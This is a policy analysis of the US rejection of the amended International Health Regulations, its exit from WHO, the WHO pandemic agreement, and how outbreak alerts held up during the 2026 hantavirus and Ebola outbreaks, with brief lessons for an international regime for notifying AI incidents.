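Article 64 also allows a non-member to leave the Regulations on six months' notice, a right the text does not give to members. The United States can therefore probably leave the Regulations if it has left WHO, as it maintains, but if it is still a member because it has not paid what it owes, they offer it no way to leave the 2005 text. A non-member that leaves must go back to applying the older sanitary agreements it had joined. Phelan and Gostin conclude that the most recent of these for the United States would be the 1969 Regulations, which in their final form covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

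### The conditions the United States set in 2006

The United States accepted the 2005 Regulations with a reservation about federalism, the division of power between the federal government and the states. It deals mainly with the duty to build surveillance, laboratories and other basic capacities. Where that work falls to the states under the US Constitution, the federal government promised only to pass the obligation to them "with a favorable recommendation". The reservation does not mention the duty to notify WHO. The federal government still has to report, although it depends partly on state health departments to learn of an outbreak.

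The United States added three statements of how it understood the text. First, it would not consider it practicable to report a health risk abroad if doing so undermined the operations of its armed forces. Second, private individuals could not enforce the Regulations in court. Third, it sought a broad duty to report, under which states had to report dangerous events of any origin, including accidental or deliberate releases of biological, chemical or radioactive material.

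Iran objected that the reservation let American states exempt themselves and that the military exception put national interests above the rules. The European Union declared that it understood the reservation to leave US obligations intact. The reservation stood because blocking it required objections from a third of the members, and it still applies.

### Living with different versions

The differences between the versions matter little for outbreak reporting, since all of them contain the same duty to notify WHO. The United States has not accepted the newer category of pandemic emergency. But every pandemic emergency is also an international emergency of the older kind, which the United States has accepted, so it should still receive the alert and the recommendations if the Director-General declares one.

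The gaps are wider in other areas. The United States has no duty to provide the new help with access to vaccines and medicines or to create a National IHR Authority. Under the usual rule for amended treaties, two states that have accepted different versions are bound towards each other by the version they share, so France, for example, could not hold the United States to the amended Article 13. It is also unclear whether a state that rejected the amendments may sit on the new implementation committee. The text opens the committee to "all States Parties", but the United States has refused the article that creates it.

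A future US government could accept the amendments more easily than it could settle the dispute over WHO membership. Under Article 63, a state can withdraw a rejection at any time by notifying the Director-General. The amendments bind the state as soon as the notice arrives, unless it adds a reservation. According to KFF, the Bush administration accepted the 2005 Regulations without a Senate vote, so a president could presumably send the notice without Senate approval.

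## Do the sovereignty objections hold up?

Most of the sovereignty objections are wrong about the law. WHO cannot order a lockdown or a travel ban under any version of the IHR, and could not under the pandemic agreement either. Critics have a stronger case when they argue that WHO's declarations put governments under political pressure. Their best evidence concerns WHO's performance at the start of COVID-19, when China withheld information and WHO was slow to challenge it. But that failure had little to do with WHO having too much power over governments.

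### Could WHO order lockdowns or travel bans?

Some supporters of the US rejection believed that WHO was about to gain the power to give countries orders. *Trump Administration Rejects ‘Ill-Advised’ WHO Pandemic Regs* (2025), from the conservative Christian news site The Washington Stand, quoted Senator Ron Johnson's warning that WHO wanted to declare emergencies inside member states, which could lead to school closures and vaccine mandates. Frank Gaffney, a foreign policy commentator, argued in the same article that WHO could declare a pandemic "unilaterally" and then dictate how countries respond.

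The amended Regulations give WHO no such power. Their full text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), defines temporary recommendations and standing recommendations (those for long-running risks) as "non-binding advice". Article 3 preserves each state's "sovereign right to legislate" on health.

Tedros told the US government that WHO "has never had the power to mandate lockdowns" (Cullinan, 2025, *WHO's Tedros*, Health Policy Watch). He added that governments can impose such measures themselves if they see the need. Gostin, who helped WHO draft the IHR, called Kennedy's claims "falsehoods" and said that the rules certainly did not affect US sovereignty. Gostin is right about lockdowns, but his claim about sovereignty goes too far, because any binding duty, including the duty to report an outbreak, limits what a government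 may lawfully do.

The fear of binding orders had some basis in the negotiations. Two early proposals would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definitions of WHO's recommendations. PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas, published an expert committee's comment that the recommendations would have remained advice even without the word. Critics could reasonably have found this unconvincing, since governments seldom propose to delete a word that makes no difference. But the negotiators kept "non-binding" in the final text, so by July 2025 the objection applied only to an abandoned draft.

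The United States had itself shown how little WHO's advice binds a government. When Tedros declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, his Emergency Committee recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. The next day Trump barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, and WHO could not stop him. The Regulations put more legal pressure on governments that restrict travel than on those that do not. They require a government to give reasons for its restrictions and let WHO ask it to reconsider, but they do not require a government to explain why it has declined to impose a lockdown.

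### How much pressure does a declaration create?

WHO's advice can influence governments without binding them. ASIL Insights (2024), a series from the American Society of International Law, notes that states can treat WHO's standing recommendations as a benchmark for their own health measures. A health minister who departs from them may have to defend that choice to parliament, the press or a court.

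HHS was therefore partly right to complain about "additional authorities" over pandemic declarations. The public will probably take the new label, "pandemic emergency", more seriously than the older one. Voters did not choose the Director-General, who decides when to use it, so the US objection to "unelected global actors" has some basis.

The Director-General is under some political control, however. Governments elect him through the World Health Assembly, and they wrote the criteria he must apply. Tedros similarly replied that member states had proposed, negotiated and adopted the amendments to improve cooperation among themselves, not to empower WHO.

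COVID-19 suggests that the pressure is real but limited. WHO's use of the word "pandemic" prompted some governments to act when its emergency declaration had not, but their measures still ranged from strict confinement at home to mostly voluntary precautions. Some pressure is also unavoidable, because an alarm that made no government reconsider its plans would be of little use.

### Do vague terms let WHO's role grow?

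The amendments contain plenty of vague language. To count as a pandemic emergency, an event must require "whole-of-government and whole-of-society approaches", a phrase the text does not define. The list of relevant health products ends with "other health technologies". States must promote equity and solidarity, but the text defines neither.

The definition of a pandemic emergency is narrower than the US criticism implies. An event must first qualify as an ordinary international emergency and then meet all the additional conditions in the definition. The Director-General therefore has less discretion to declare a pandemic emergency than an ordinary one.

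The better argument about expansion concerns the Assembly's power to make regulations that bind every state that does not opt out. Phelan and Gostin, who support the amendments, argue that governments affirmed a broad reading of this power by adopting them. The amended rules deal with financing and access to medicines, which go beyond the quarantine measures of the early Regulations. Phelan and Gostin welcome the broad reading because it could make future law-making more responsive, but a critic could accept their legal analysis and find it worrying for the same reason.

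This is the most persuasive form of the sovereignty objection, because new duties can bind a country without a vote in its legislature. The right to reject them is a strong safeguard, as the United States showed when it refused the whole package with a short note. But it works only if a government notices the new duties and rejects them in time, and legislatures have to rely on the government to do so.

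### Censorship and digital documents

Kennedy said the amendments "open the door" to the "narrative management, propaganda, and censorship" that he saw during the COVID-19 pandemic. The relevant passage, in Annex 1 of the amended Regulations, lists risk communication, including addressing misinformation and disinformation, among the capacities each country should develop. The annex does not specify how to address them, so a government could publish accurate information quickly or press social media companies to remove posts.

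Tedros answered that people need timely information in an emergency and that using outbreaks for propaganda would be "destructive and disastrous". Gostin said that the Regulations promote accurate information and protect civil liberties. Article 3 partly supports him, since it requires full respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms. WHO also gains no power to remove anything from the internet, and the US government would still have to obey the US constitution's free speech protections.

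Neither man dealt with the risk that a repressive government might cite the new wording to justify silencing people. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues about a dangerous new illness. They needed no international rule for this, but a duty to address misinformation could make such conduct seem more respectable. The risk is greater for people in countries that protect speech weakly than for Americans.

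The complaint that countries must adopt digital health documents is much weaker. Amended Article 35 lets countries issue health documents, such as vaccination certificates, in digital or non-digital form, and WHO is to draw up technical guidance for both. Gaffney's claim that WHO wants a digital identity for "every man, woman, and child on the planet" has no basis in the amendments.

### Do the equity clauses redistribute products and money?

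The IHR amendments set no fixed contribution of money or medicines. HHS was right that they promote WHO's ability to facilitate "equitable access", but they do not let WHO take vaccines from the United States.

The pandemic agreement would go further than the IHR amendments, and some critics have confused the two. Under Article 12 of the text that WHO (2025) submitted to the Assembly, "participating" manufacturers would sign contracts with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, each would aim to make 20 percent of its production of vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO. It would donate at least 10 percent of production and reserve the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices. The Washington Stand's article treated the agreement and the amendments as a single agreement and wrongly claimed that nations would have to give WHO 20 percent of these products as they were produced.

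This is redistribution, which is why developing countries sought it. It would also give the Director-General's declaration of a pandemic emergency a direct legal effect, because it would trigger the companies' obligations. But a company would owe the doses only because it had signed a contract, and the unfinished annex still has to define "participating manufacturer".

The agreement would also require governments to develop policies on fair access for the research contracts they fund, which might cover prices and licences for manufacturers in developing countries. Technology transfers would be "as mutually agreed", which the agreement defines as "willingly undertaken". A government could reasonably dislike these terms, especially if it has a large pharmaceutical industry, but it could avoid them by staying out of the agreement.

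### China's silence and WHO's deference

The more serious critics of WHO focus on its record. In a RealClearWorld article, Brett Schaefer and Roger Bate, a health policy researcher, argue that COVID-19 was the crisis WHO existed to confront, and that WHO delayed warnings and deferred to governments when it should have used independent judgment. They say it then sought more authority through the amendments and the pandemic agreement without seriously examining its mistakes.

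The events of January 2020 support much of the criticism, although China was responsible for most of the early delay. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website, not from an official notification. On 1 January it asked China to verify the reports. The Regulations require an answer within 24 hours, but China didn't reply until 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but no sequence was public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released one without official permission. The authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day.

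On 14 January WHO was still repeating China's preliminary finding that there was no clear evidence of spread between people. China confirmed such spread on 20 January. WHO's Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January but was divided, and Tedros did not declare an emergency until 30 January. In the meantime he visited Beijing and praised China's openness.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020. If so, WHO declared the emergency about eight days late. China took almost three weeks from the first public notice to confirm that the virus was spreading between people. WHO had no right to enter Wuhan without China's consent, and public criticism might have led China to withdraw what access it had given. But this does not excuse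 WHO's praise of China, which misled other governments about how much China was sharing.

The panel's work also weakens Schaefer and Bate's claim that WHO avoided a serious review. The panel recommended that WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. Governments included neither power in the 2024 amendments.

The US objections to WHO are therefore hard to reconcile. If WHO yielded to China because it depended on China's consent, the natural remedy is to let WHO act without that consent. But that power would also apply to the United States, and would intrude on its sovereignty far more than anything in the amendments. A government can consistently want WHO to be more independent of China and to have less power over its own country, but it cannot easily get both from rules that apply equally to everyone.

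China remained a WHO member and a party to the IHR throughout, and it suffered no penalty under the Regulations. In June 2025 WHO's advisory group on the origins of the virus reported that China had still not provided the early genetic sequences and information about the Wuhan laboratories that the group had requested. A country can stay in a notification system and still withhold the information that others need most. US and Chinese membership in an AI notification regime would therefore not ensure that either country reported honestly.

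Schaefer and Bate want the United States to rely more on agreements with individual countries to detect outbreaks and share data and samples. They call for "independent verification, and consequences for non-performance", both of which WHO lacked in Wuhan. But China would also have to consent to inspections under such an agreement. They acknowledge that WHO has a critical role in outbreak intelligence, and that leaving without a strategy would create avoidable vulnerabilities. They would keep US access to WHO's system for finding early signs of outbreaks in public sources.

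### The pandemic agreement's sovereignty clause

The pandemic agreement addresses the fear of WHO commands more directly than the IHR do. Article 22 denies WHO's secretariat, including the Director-General, "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. It specifically bars WHO from requiring countries to ban travellers, mandate vaccines or impose lockdowns.

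The clause limits WHO's officials but does not cancel the duties that governments would accept by joining. A state that joined would also be bound for at least three years, because it could give notice of withdrawal only after two years and the withdrawal would take effect a year after that.

On 19 May 2025 a committee of the Assembly approved the agreement by 124 votes to none. According to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025), eleven countries abstained: Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day.

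Sovereignty was only one of the reasons for abstaining. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said the agreement "violates the principle of sovereignty of the member states", as The Irish Times' *More than 120 countries back treaty to share vaccines in pandemics* (2025) reported. Russia also raised sovereignty, according to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025), while Poland wanted to complete a domestic review first. Iran had almost the opposite complaint, regretting the lack of binding commitments on access to medical products and technology.

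The United States did not take part in the vote. In a video shown to the Assembly, Kennedy said the agreement would "lock in all of the dysfunction of the WHO pandemic response" and that the United States would not participate. He was mainly objecting to WHO's performance, and a clause protecting national law could not resolve that objection.

### Why the annex is still unfinished

The annex on sharing pathogens has caused more trouble than the sovereignty clause. The agreement promises to put the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing" with the sharing of pathogens. Governments missed their first deadline for finishing the annex, the Assembly of May 2026. WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that governments needed more time and would aim for the Assembly of May 2027, or a special session later in 2026 if they finished sooner.

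The main dispute is over how firmly manufacturers must commit to sharing vaccines and medicines. Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reports that Nigeria called for binding obligations on benefits, technology transfer and licences. Pakistan accused some governments of trying to "hollow out" the promise of equal footing. The European Union replied that the system must encourage research and innovation, or companies would not take it up.

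In July 2026 the African group and the European Union each proposed a model. Both would use a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, existing sequence databases and binding contracts (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). They differ on who should hold the pathogens and data, what conditions others would have to meet to use them, and when a user would start to owe something in return. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, with WHO negotiating the rest with each company.

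In November, after two weeks of meetings, the talks' Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). But Buder had found in July that negotiators thought a special session before May 2027 was unlikely.

These talks have stalled because the remaining governments disagree about what countries should receive in return for sharing pathogens, so the US departure cannot be the whole explanation. Governments can report outbreaks without settling that question, but they cannot complete the agreement until they do.

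### The vote against a non-binding declaration

In autumn 2026 the United States also opposed a declaration on pandemics at the UN General Assembly. The declaration was political and could not bind any country. Leaders had planned to approve it by consensus on 25 September, but the United States and a few other countries blocked this by objecting. The General Assembly adopted it on 12 October by 153 votes to three, allAfrica (2026) reported. Argentina and Israel voted against it with the United States, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained.

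The draft covered much more than outbreak alerts. ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026) listed provisions on health misinformation, financing, laboratories, access to vaccines, and universal access to family planning and sexual health services by 2030. Erica Schwartz, director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), objected to "divisive ideologies that lack definitional consensus", according to World Socialist Web Site's *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026). She also objected to references to the unfinished annex, which she described as part of an agreement that had "failed to achieve international consensus". The Assembly had formally adopted that agreement by consensus, though without US participation and with eleven abstentions.

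Other governments had reservations too. The European Union thought the declaration did too little for financial accountability. It also opposed language supporting compulsory licensing, which lets a government authorise production of a patented product without the patent holder's consent. Italy objected to a larger role for WHO. But no EU country voted against the declaration or abstained.

The United States objected to the declaration's political content and to its support for a separate negotiation. The declaration imposed no legal obligations, so fear of being legally bound cannot explain the US vote. A non-binding international text may therefore still fail to win US support if it covers disputed social and economic questions.

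### Which objections would apply to a bare duty to report?

A bare duty to report would require a government only to notify others of a dangerous event. It would not give the recipient any role in the response or oblige anyone to share products or money. Most of the US objections to the 2024 amendments would not apply to such a duty, but some would.

| Objection | Would it apply to a bare duty to report? |
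|---|---|
| WHO could order lockdowns or travel bans | No. It concerns powers over the response. |
| Vague terms invite expansion | Yes, if the rules do not define clearly what governments must report. |
| Information duties encourage censorship | Mostly no. It concerns the duty to address misinformation. |
| Countries must adopt digital health documents | No. It concerns travel documents. |
| Equity clauses redistribute products and money | No. It concerns access and financing. |
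| Unelected officials gain power | Only if they can publish reports or declare emergencies. |
| The organisation yields to China | Yes. It could tolerate late or false reports from a powerful member. |

The US record suggests that reporting is the less controversial part of the health rules. HHS did not mention the 24-hour duty to notify WHO in its July 2025 statement on the amendments. In 2006 the United States wanted a broad duty to report, with a military exception. An AI notification regime would probably face a demand for the same exception, since the most capable models have military uses.

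Limiting an international body to receiving reports of AI incidents would not guarantee US participation. The United States could still accuse the body of being too close to China, as it accused WHO, especially if China reported an incident late and the body stayed silent.

A bare duty to report may also offer countries too little in return. In 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples from WHO's laboratories because companies abroad could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Developing countries are making a similar argument in the talks on the annex. The provisions that the United States sees as an unwelcome addition to a warning system give these countries a reason to take part in it.

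The bargain would be different for AI. The countries most likely to have a serious incident to report would include the United States and China, which need little in the way of donated products or financial help. Each would have more reason to want prompt and truthful warnings from the other, but China's conduct in January 2020 makes a promise of such warnings the hardest to trust.

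## Did outbreak alerts keep flowing after the US exit?

Outbreak alerts continued in 2026 and still reached the United States. The exit did more damage to everyday contact between US scientists and WHO, and to WHO's budget and staff. Two outbreaks tested the new arrangement within four months of the declared exit. A hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship ended after 13 cases, while an Ebola outbreak in central Africa had killed more than 6,000 people by December.

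### Hantavirus on the MV Hondius

People usually catch hantaviruses from rodents, but the Andes virus, a South American hantavirus, can also spread between people. It spread on the MV Hondius, a Dutch-flagged cruise ship that left Argentina on 1 April 2026 with 147 passengers and crew. WHO (2026) published a history of each early case, and KFF's *The Hantavirus Outbreak Is a Test Case for the U.S. Public Health* (2026) gives the dates of the US response.

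- 11 April: A man who had spent three months travelling in South America died on board, five days after falling ill. Nobody tested him for a virus.
- 26 April: A woman who had travelled with him died in Johannesburg. She had left the ship at St Helena two days earlier.
- 27 April: A third patient left the ship at Ascension Island for intensive care in South Africa.
- 2 May: Tests showed that the third patient had a hantavirus. The United Kingdom's Focal Point notified WHO of a cluster of severe respiratory illness on the ship. A third person died the same day.
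- 4 May: WHO published its first public notice of the outbreak.
- 6 May: The CDC sent a team to the ship.
- 8 May: The CDC issued a health alert to American doctors and other health care providers. WHO's count had reached eight cases, and it had shared its risk assessment and guidance with Focal Points worldwide through a secure website.

The reporting duty worked as intended, since the United Kingdom notified WHO on the day the test result came in. Three weeks had already passed because nobody had recognised the first death as the start of an outbreak, and US membership of WHO would have made little difference to that delay.

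Focal Points then exchanged passenger lists by nationality so that each country could find its own citizens. Health authorities followed up contacts in 33 countries and territories. By 2 July WHO (2026) considered the outbreak contained, with 13 cases and three deaths. All 13 patients had been on the ship.

The US response was slower than the international one, though not as slow as some critics suggested. WHO first heard of the outbreak on 2 May. The CDC sent a team four days later and alerted American doctors two days after that. Mandavilli, in the New York Times article *Hantavirus, Ebola, COVID*, noted that the US response began nearly a month after the first death, but that count includes the time before WHO knew. Some Americans had left the ship in April and were already home, as Paun, Friedman and Gardner (2026) reported in *UN health agency chief says hantavirus outbreak shows why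 US should rejoin*. Symptoms can take up to eight weeks to appear, so a doctor could have seen a case during those six days without any warning from the CDC. The delay did no visible harm, but it would have been harmful with a more contagious virus.

### Which channels closed?

WHO and KFF described US contact with WHO during the outbreak differently. On 7 May, Tedros told reporters that things were "as they used to be", with information moving in both directions, according to The Peninsula. Mahamud, his director of emergency alert, said the exchange with the CDC was especially good. Five days later, KFF found that the exit had closed some direct channels and that the US government was relying on more informal ones.

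Both accounts can be true. Mahamud was talking about technical exchanges under the Regulations, which still bind the United States. KFF did not say which channels had closed, but they presumably included WHO's regular briefings for member states during the outbreak. Tedros also had a reason to stress the positive, since he hoped the outbreak would persuade the United States to reconsider leaving.

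His description was too generous in one respect. The US government had barred staff of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), its main research institute for such diseases, from communicating with WHO, although WHO was still willing to talk to them. Huynh (2026), in *Trump Admin Bars Key U.S. Researchers From Global Virus Response Talk*, summarised a CNN report that dated the ban to the hantavirus outbreak.

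### What did the United States know about Ebola, and when?

The second outbreak began in Ituri, a conflict-ridden province in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. The first death officials linked to it occurred on 20 April, according to Kent and Hansler's CNN report, *US funding cuts have hampered response to the deadly Ebola crisis*. The CDC estimated that the first infection occurred around 1 April (Think Global Health, 2026).

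WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) recounts that WHO received an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness that had killed four health workers within four days. Local laboratories could not test for the Bundibugyo virus, so samples had to go more than a thousand miles to Kinshasa, the capital. The laboratory there confirmed the virus on 15 May, and the government declared an outbreak the same day.

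The loss of US money and staff did not stop WHO from raising the alarm early. Tedros declared an international emergency on 17 May, two days before his Emergency Committee met. According to KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026), the equivalent declaration took 141 days from the first confirmed cases in West Africa in 2014, and almost a year in the DRC's 2018 to 2020 epidemic, when the committee at first saw no regional threat.

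CDC incident manager Satish Pillai said at a press conference that the agency learned of the outbreak on 14 May, one day before the public did (NPR, 2026). WHO had received the first signal nine days before the CDC did and, according to Mandavilli, alerted other health authorities at that time.

It is hard to say how much of this delay came from the exit. The first signal concerned an unidentified illness, and WHO waited for the laboratory result before announcing anything publicly. The Regulations also limit what WHO may pass to other governments at an early stage, so some WHO members may have waited just as long. Mandavilli's account implies that others heard sooner, and Americans working inside WHO might once have passed the news on informally. But the CDC had nearly 30 staff of its own in the DRC, by Pillai's count, and about 100 in Uganda, so it could have heard of the deaths without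 WHO's help.

### Scientists in the room who did not speak

The NIAID ban eased slightly once Ebola appeared. An email to staff on 18 May allowed groups of up to three experts to join WHO's online meetings in a "listening capacity". Anyone with a research question had to send it up the chain of command, and HHS would handle any follow-up with WHO. After CNN reported this, an administration official said up to 30 NIAID employees could now attend, according to IBTimes UK's *US Restricts Disease Experts from Communicating With WHO Amid Ebola Outbreak*.

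Similar limits seem to have applied in the field. In June, Health Policy Watch's *US Support for Ebola Response is Unclear Amid Opaque Funds Disbursement* cited unnamed sources who said US officials in the DRC could not advise or engage with WHO officials and sometimes ignored them in meetings. The State Department did not answer the outlet's questions about this. Chikwe Ihekweazu, WHO's head of emergencies, said working without his American colleagues was "painful" and that they felt the same.

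Gostin described the policy as erratic. By his account, senior WHO and HHS leaders talked, and scientists shared data in the field. But CDC officials attended some WHO activities, refused to attend others, and sometimes attended without speaking. He said that scientific information often moved mostly one way, from WHO to the CDC. Gostin is a firm critic of the withdrawal, but his account fits the NIAID email, which told staff to listen.

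The response plan of the DRC, WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, named the US CDC as a co-lead for disease surveillance and laboratory work. But KFF found that, for the first time in a major Ebola outbreak, the United States was not formally coordinating with WHO. It instead worked directly with other UN bodies, including the World Food Programme and UNICEF.

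### Closed borders

The United States restricted travel soon after WHO declared the emergency. It barred foreigners, including permanent US residents, who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. In July it also stopped its own citizens from boarding flights home within 21 days of being in the DRC. WHO had advised against entry restrictions.

The United States had never used such restrictions in earlier Ebola outbreaks, according to Catherine Worsnop, who studies global health cooperation at the University of Maryland (Clary, 2026, *Hantavirus and Ebola strain a post-Trump global health system*). She said it had always brought exposed citizens home for monitoring, and none of them had spread the disease. This time it sent them to Europe or to a quarantine camp at an air base in Kenya.

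In CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), Pillai defended the measures as one layer of protection against a growing outbreak, along with screening travellers as they left affected countries and arrived in the United States. But the measures also kept American volunteers away. Franklin Graham, who heads the Christian aid group Samaritan's Purse, told Reuters that Americans had once made up 80 percent of the staff in the group's Ebola treatment centres in the DRC and now made up about 20 percent (Abutaleb, Lewis and colleagues, *How Trump's America First policy hit the Ebola response in Congo*, 2026). The quarantine rules had more than doubled the cost of sending each American.

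The exit from WHO did not cause these restrictions. Canada, Bahrain, Jordan and Rwanda imposed similar ones, and the United States ignored WHO's travel advice in 2020, when it was still a member. The restrictions still matter for notification because, as Worsnop warned, such measures discourage governments from sharing information.

### How the Ebola outbreak developed

By the end of July the epidemic was the largest Ebola outbreak ever recorded in the DRC, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2026). Uganda's outbreak ended in August after 42 days without a new confirmed case, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak following completion of 42-day countdown* (2026). Kenya and Nigeria later had cases too, but WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported in November that both had started the same 42-day countdown.

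The DRC did not have the same success. By 2 December WHO had counted 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths there. Health workers were following up about 80 percent of known patients' contacts each week, below the target of 95 percent. WHO and Africa CDC estimated that the response would need another $1.58 billion by May 2027, according to Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026).

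The early international alert did not bring the epidemic under control. Notification gives other governments time to act, but it does not provide safe roads, laboratories, vaccines or families' trust.

### Why was Ebola found so late?

The virus had probably been spreading for at least two weeks, and perhaps more than a month, before WHO heard of it. Rubio blamed WHO for being "a little late to identify this thing", though he conceded that a rural area in a war-torn country was hard to reach. Tedros replied that WHO had sent teams, supplies and emergency money within days, according to AVAC (2026), an HIV prevention group. Atul Gawande, who ran global health programmes at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) under Biden, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the administration's criticism was "the height of hypocrisy" because the administration had cut funding for Ebola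 surveillance in the region.

The administration had closed USAID, the government's foreign aid agency, in 2025. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation working in eastern DRC, told CNN that it lost much of its US funding for outbreak preparedness that March. It believed such cuts had helped delay detection. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former US official who leads Refugees International, argued that American-funded health workers would once have reported a cluster of unexplained haemorrhagic fever to the US government, but now had hardly anyone to report it to.

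A senior State Department official answered that no USAID person or programme in the area would have detected the virus. A former USAID official conceded to Kent and Hansler that the agency had no programmes in Ituri, but believed it could still have helped by connecting health officials, charities and donors. That is plausible, but nobody can show that it would have saved a particular number of days.

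The CDC had also lost as much as a third of its staff under the administration, according to WBUR's *Inside a diminished CDC as it confronts Ebola* (2026), and by May it had gone more than nine months without a confirmed director. Health policy analysts told CNN that the State Department had withheld about $700 million meant for the CDC's work on HIV abroad, money that also pays for laboratories and surveillance. The department denied this.

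These changes all happened within about 16 months, so their effects are hard to separate. The aid cuts seem more likely than the WHO exit to have delayed detection. They left clinics in Ituri short of staff and gloves, which would have happened even if the United States had stayed in WHO. Without the cuts, more people would have been in a position to notice the first deaths. But the virus was rare and the area dangerous, so the outbreak might have escaped notice anyway. Semafor's *Ebola outbreak prompts scrutiny of Trump cuts* (2026) reported that critics drew a similar distinction, linking the aid cuts to late detection and the WHO exit to a weaker US response.

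### What WHO lost

The United States had provided about 18 percent of WHO's budget, according to *America First is Not America Absent* (Liu, 2026), an essay by a former president of the staff association at WHO's headquarters. Member states approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21 percent less than WHO had first proposed. To help close a gap of about $1.7 billion, WHO planned to cut roughly a quarter of its workforce by June 2026, the month after both outbreaks came to light. Konyndyk told NPR that WHO's emergency division had also shrunk, mainly because of the US withdrawal.

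Liu thinks WHO managed the cuts badly, dismissing thousands of front-line staff while keeping many consultants. The United Kingdom, Germany and Canada, as well as the United States, cut foreign aid in 2025, when it fell by around 23 percent worldwide. China promised WHO $500 million that year, but by June 2026 it had committed only $2 million to the Ebola response, less than half of what South Africa had pledged.

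The recall of US personnel ended secondments, under which agencies such as the CDC lent specialists to WHO. WHO lost their expertise, and the United States no longer had these colleagues in place to hear of a worrying report before it became an official notice. Their departure may have reduced US access to early information more than the formal end of membership did.

### Which functions survived?

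| Function | After the exit | Main evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Survived | Governments reported both outbreaks to WHO, which shared alerts through the Focal Points. |
| Analysis | Survived in a weaker form | Scientists still exchanged data, but irregularly, and the US government told some of them only to listen. |
| Field response | Continued, mostly separately from WHO | The CDC had 23 field staff in the DRC and over 100 in Uganda by July, but far fewer American volunteers came. |
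| Funding | Survived for the emergency, but not for WHO | The United States pledged $375 million to the Ebola response and had stopped paying WHO. |

The funding figures suggest that the United States did not simply retreat. The $375 million was 41 percent of what all donors had pledged by July, the same share that the United States paid in West Africa a decade earlier. The government announced its first $23 million four days after the laboratory result, and KFF judged the response about as fast as those to the two previous large outbreaks. The CDC opened its emergency operations centre within two days of confirmation, compared with ten months in the epidemic of 2018 to 2020.

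Coordination was worse. Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, said in June that he did not know how much US money would support the response. Ugandan officials said they were unaware of the treatment clinics the State Department had announced for the region. Other donors were slow too. By 4 June, less than $2 million of the roughly $498 million pledged had reached the affected countries.

Both outbreaks began outside the United States, so they show whether the country would still receive alerts, but not whether it would promptly report an outbreak of its own. Tedros said in early May that information was coming from the US side, but Gostin's later account suggests that less was coming from the United States. For an AI notification regime, reports from the United States would matter at least as much as reports to it.

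### Deals with one country at a time

The administration's replacement for WHO, the America First Global Health Strategy of September 2025, relies on deals with individual countries. Worsnop said that most of the deals give countries less aid than before and tie it to US access to health information and natural resources. The deals give governments that sign them a clear reason to share information with the United States, which the Regulations do not.

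The DRC signed such an agreement in February 2026, three months before the Ebola outbreak came to light. Under it, US funding will fall over time and the DRC will take over more of the cost and the work. Even with the agreement in place, the CDC did not learn of the outbreak until the day before the public announcement. That is a poor first result, though three months is too short to judge the agreement fairly.

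The administration also proposed to build its own global disease surveillance system. Worsnop said the estimated cost was up to three times what the United States used to pay WHO each year. If that counts both dues and voluntary payments, which HHS put at about $680 million together, the system could cost around $2 billion a year. She doubted that it would match what WHO can already do. One difficulty would be reaching other governments. Contact tracing in the hantavirus outbreak involved 33 countries and territories, and WHO could reach their governments through an existing network. The United States would need to negotiate comparable access with each of them, including those it is on bad terms with.

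### States that stayed in contact

The US states of California, Illinois, New York and Wisconsin announced that they would join WHO's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN). The network connects laboratories, universities, governments and public health institutes that share information about outbreaks and help respond to them. All four states also belong to the Governors Public Health Alliance, which several governors formed to make up for federal domestic health policy.

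Membership of GOARN lets state scientists learn from WHO's technical work and contribute to it, which can restore some of the lost scientific contact. But it does not make a state a party to the Regulations. A health department in California that finds a dangerous new virus still depends on the federal government to notify WHO officially, and confidential notices from other countries still go to the federal Focal Point.

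### Is the United States free riding?

Worsnop argues that the United States "continues to free ride" because it benefits when WHO helps contain an outbreak but no longer contributes money or staff. WHO has no good way to stop this. Containing a virus on a cruise ship protects Americans whether or not their government pays its dues. Withholding alerts from the United States would break WHO's own obligations under the Regulations and make the country more likely to pass infections on to countries that do pay.

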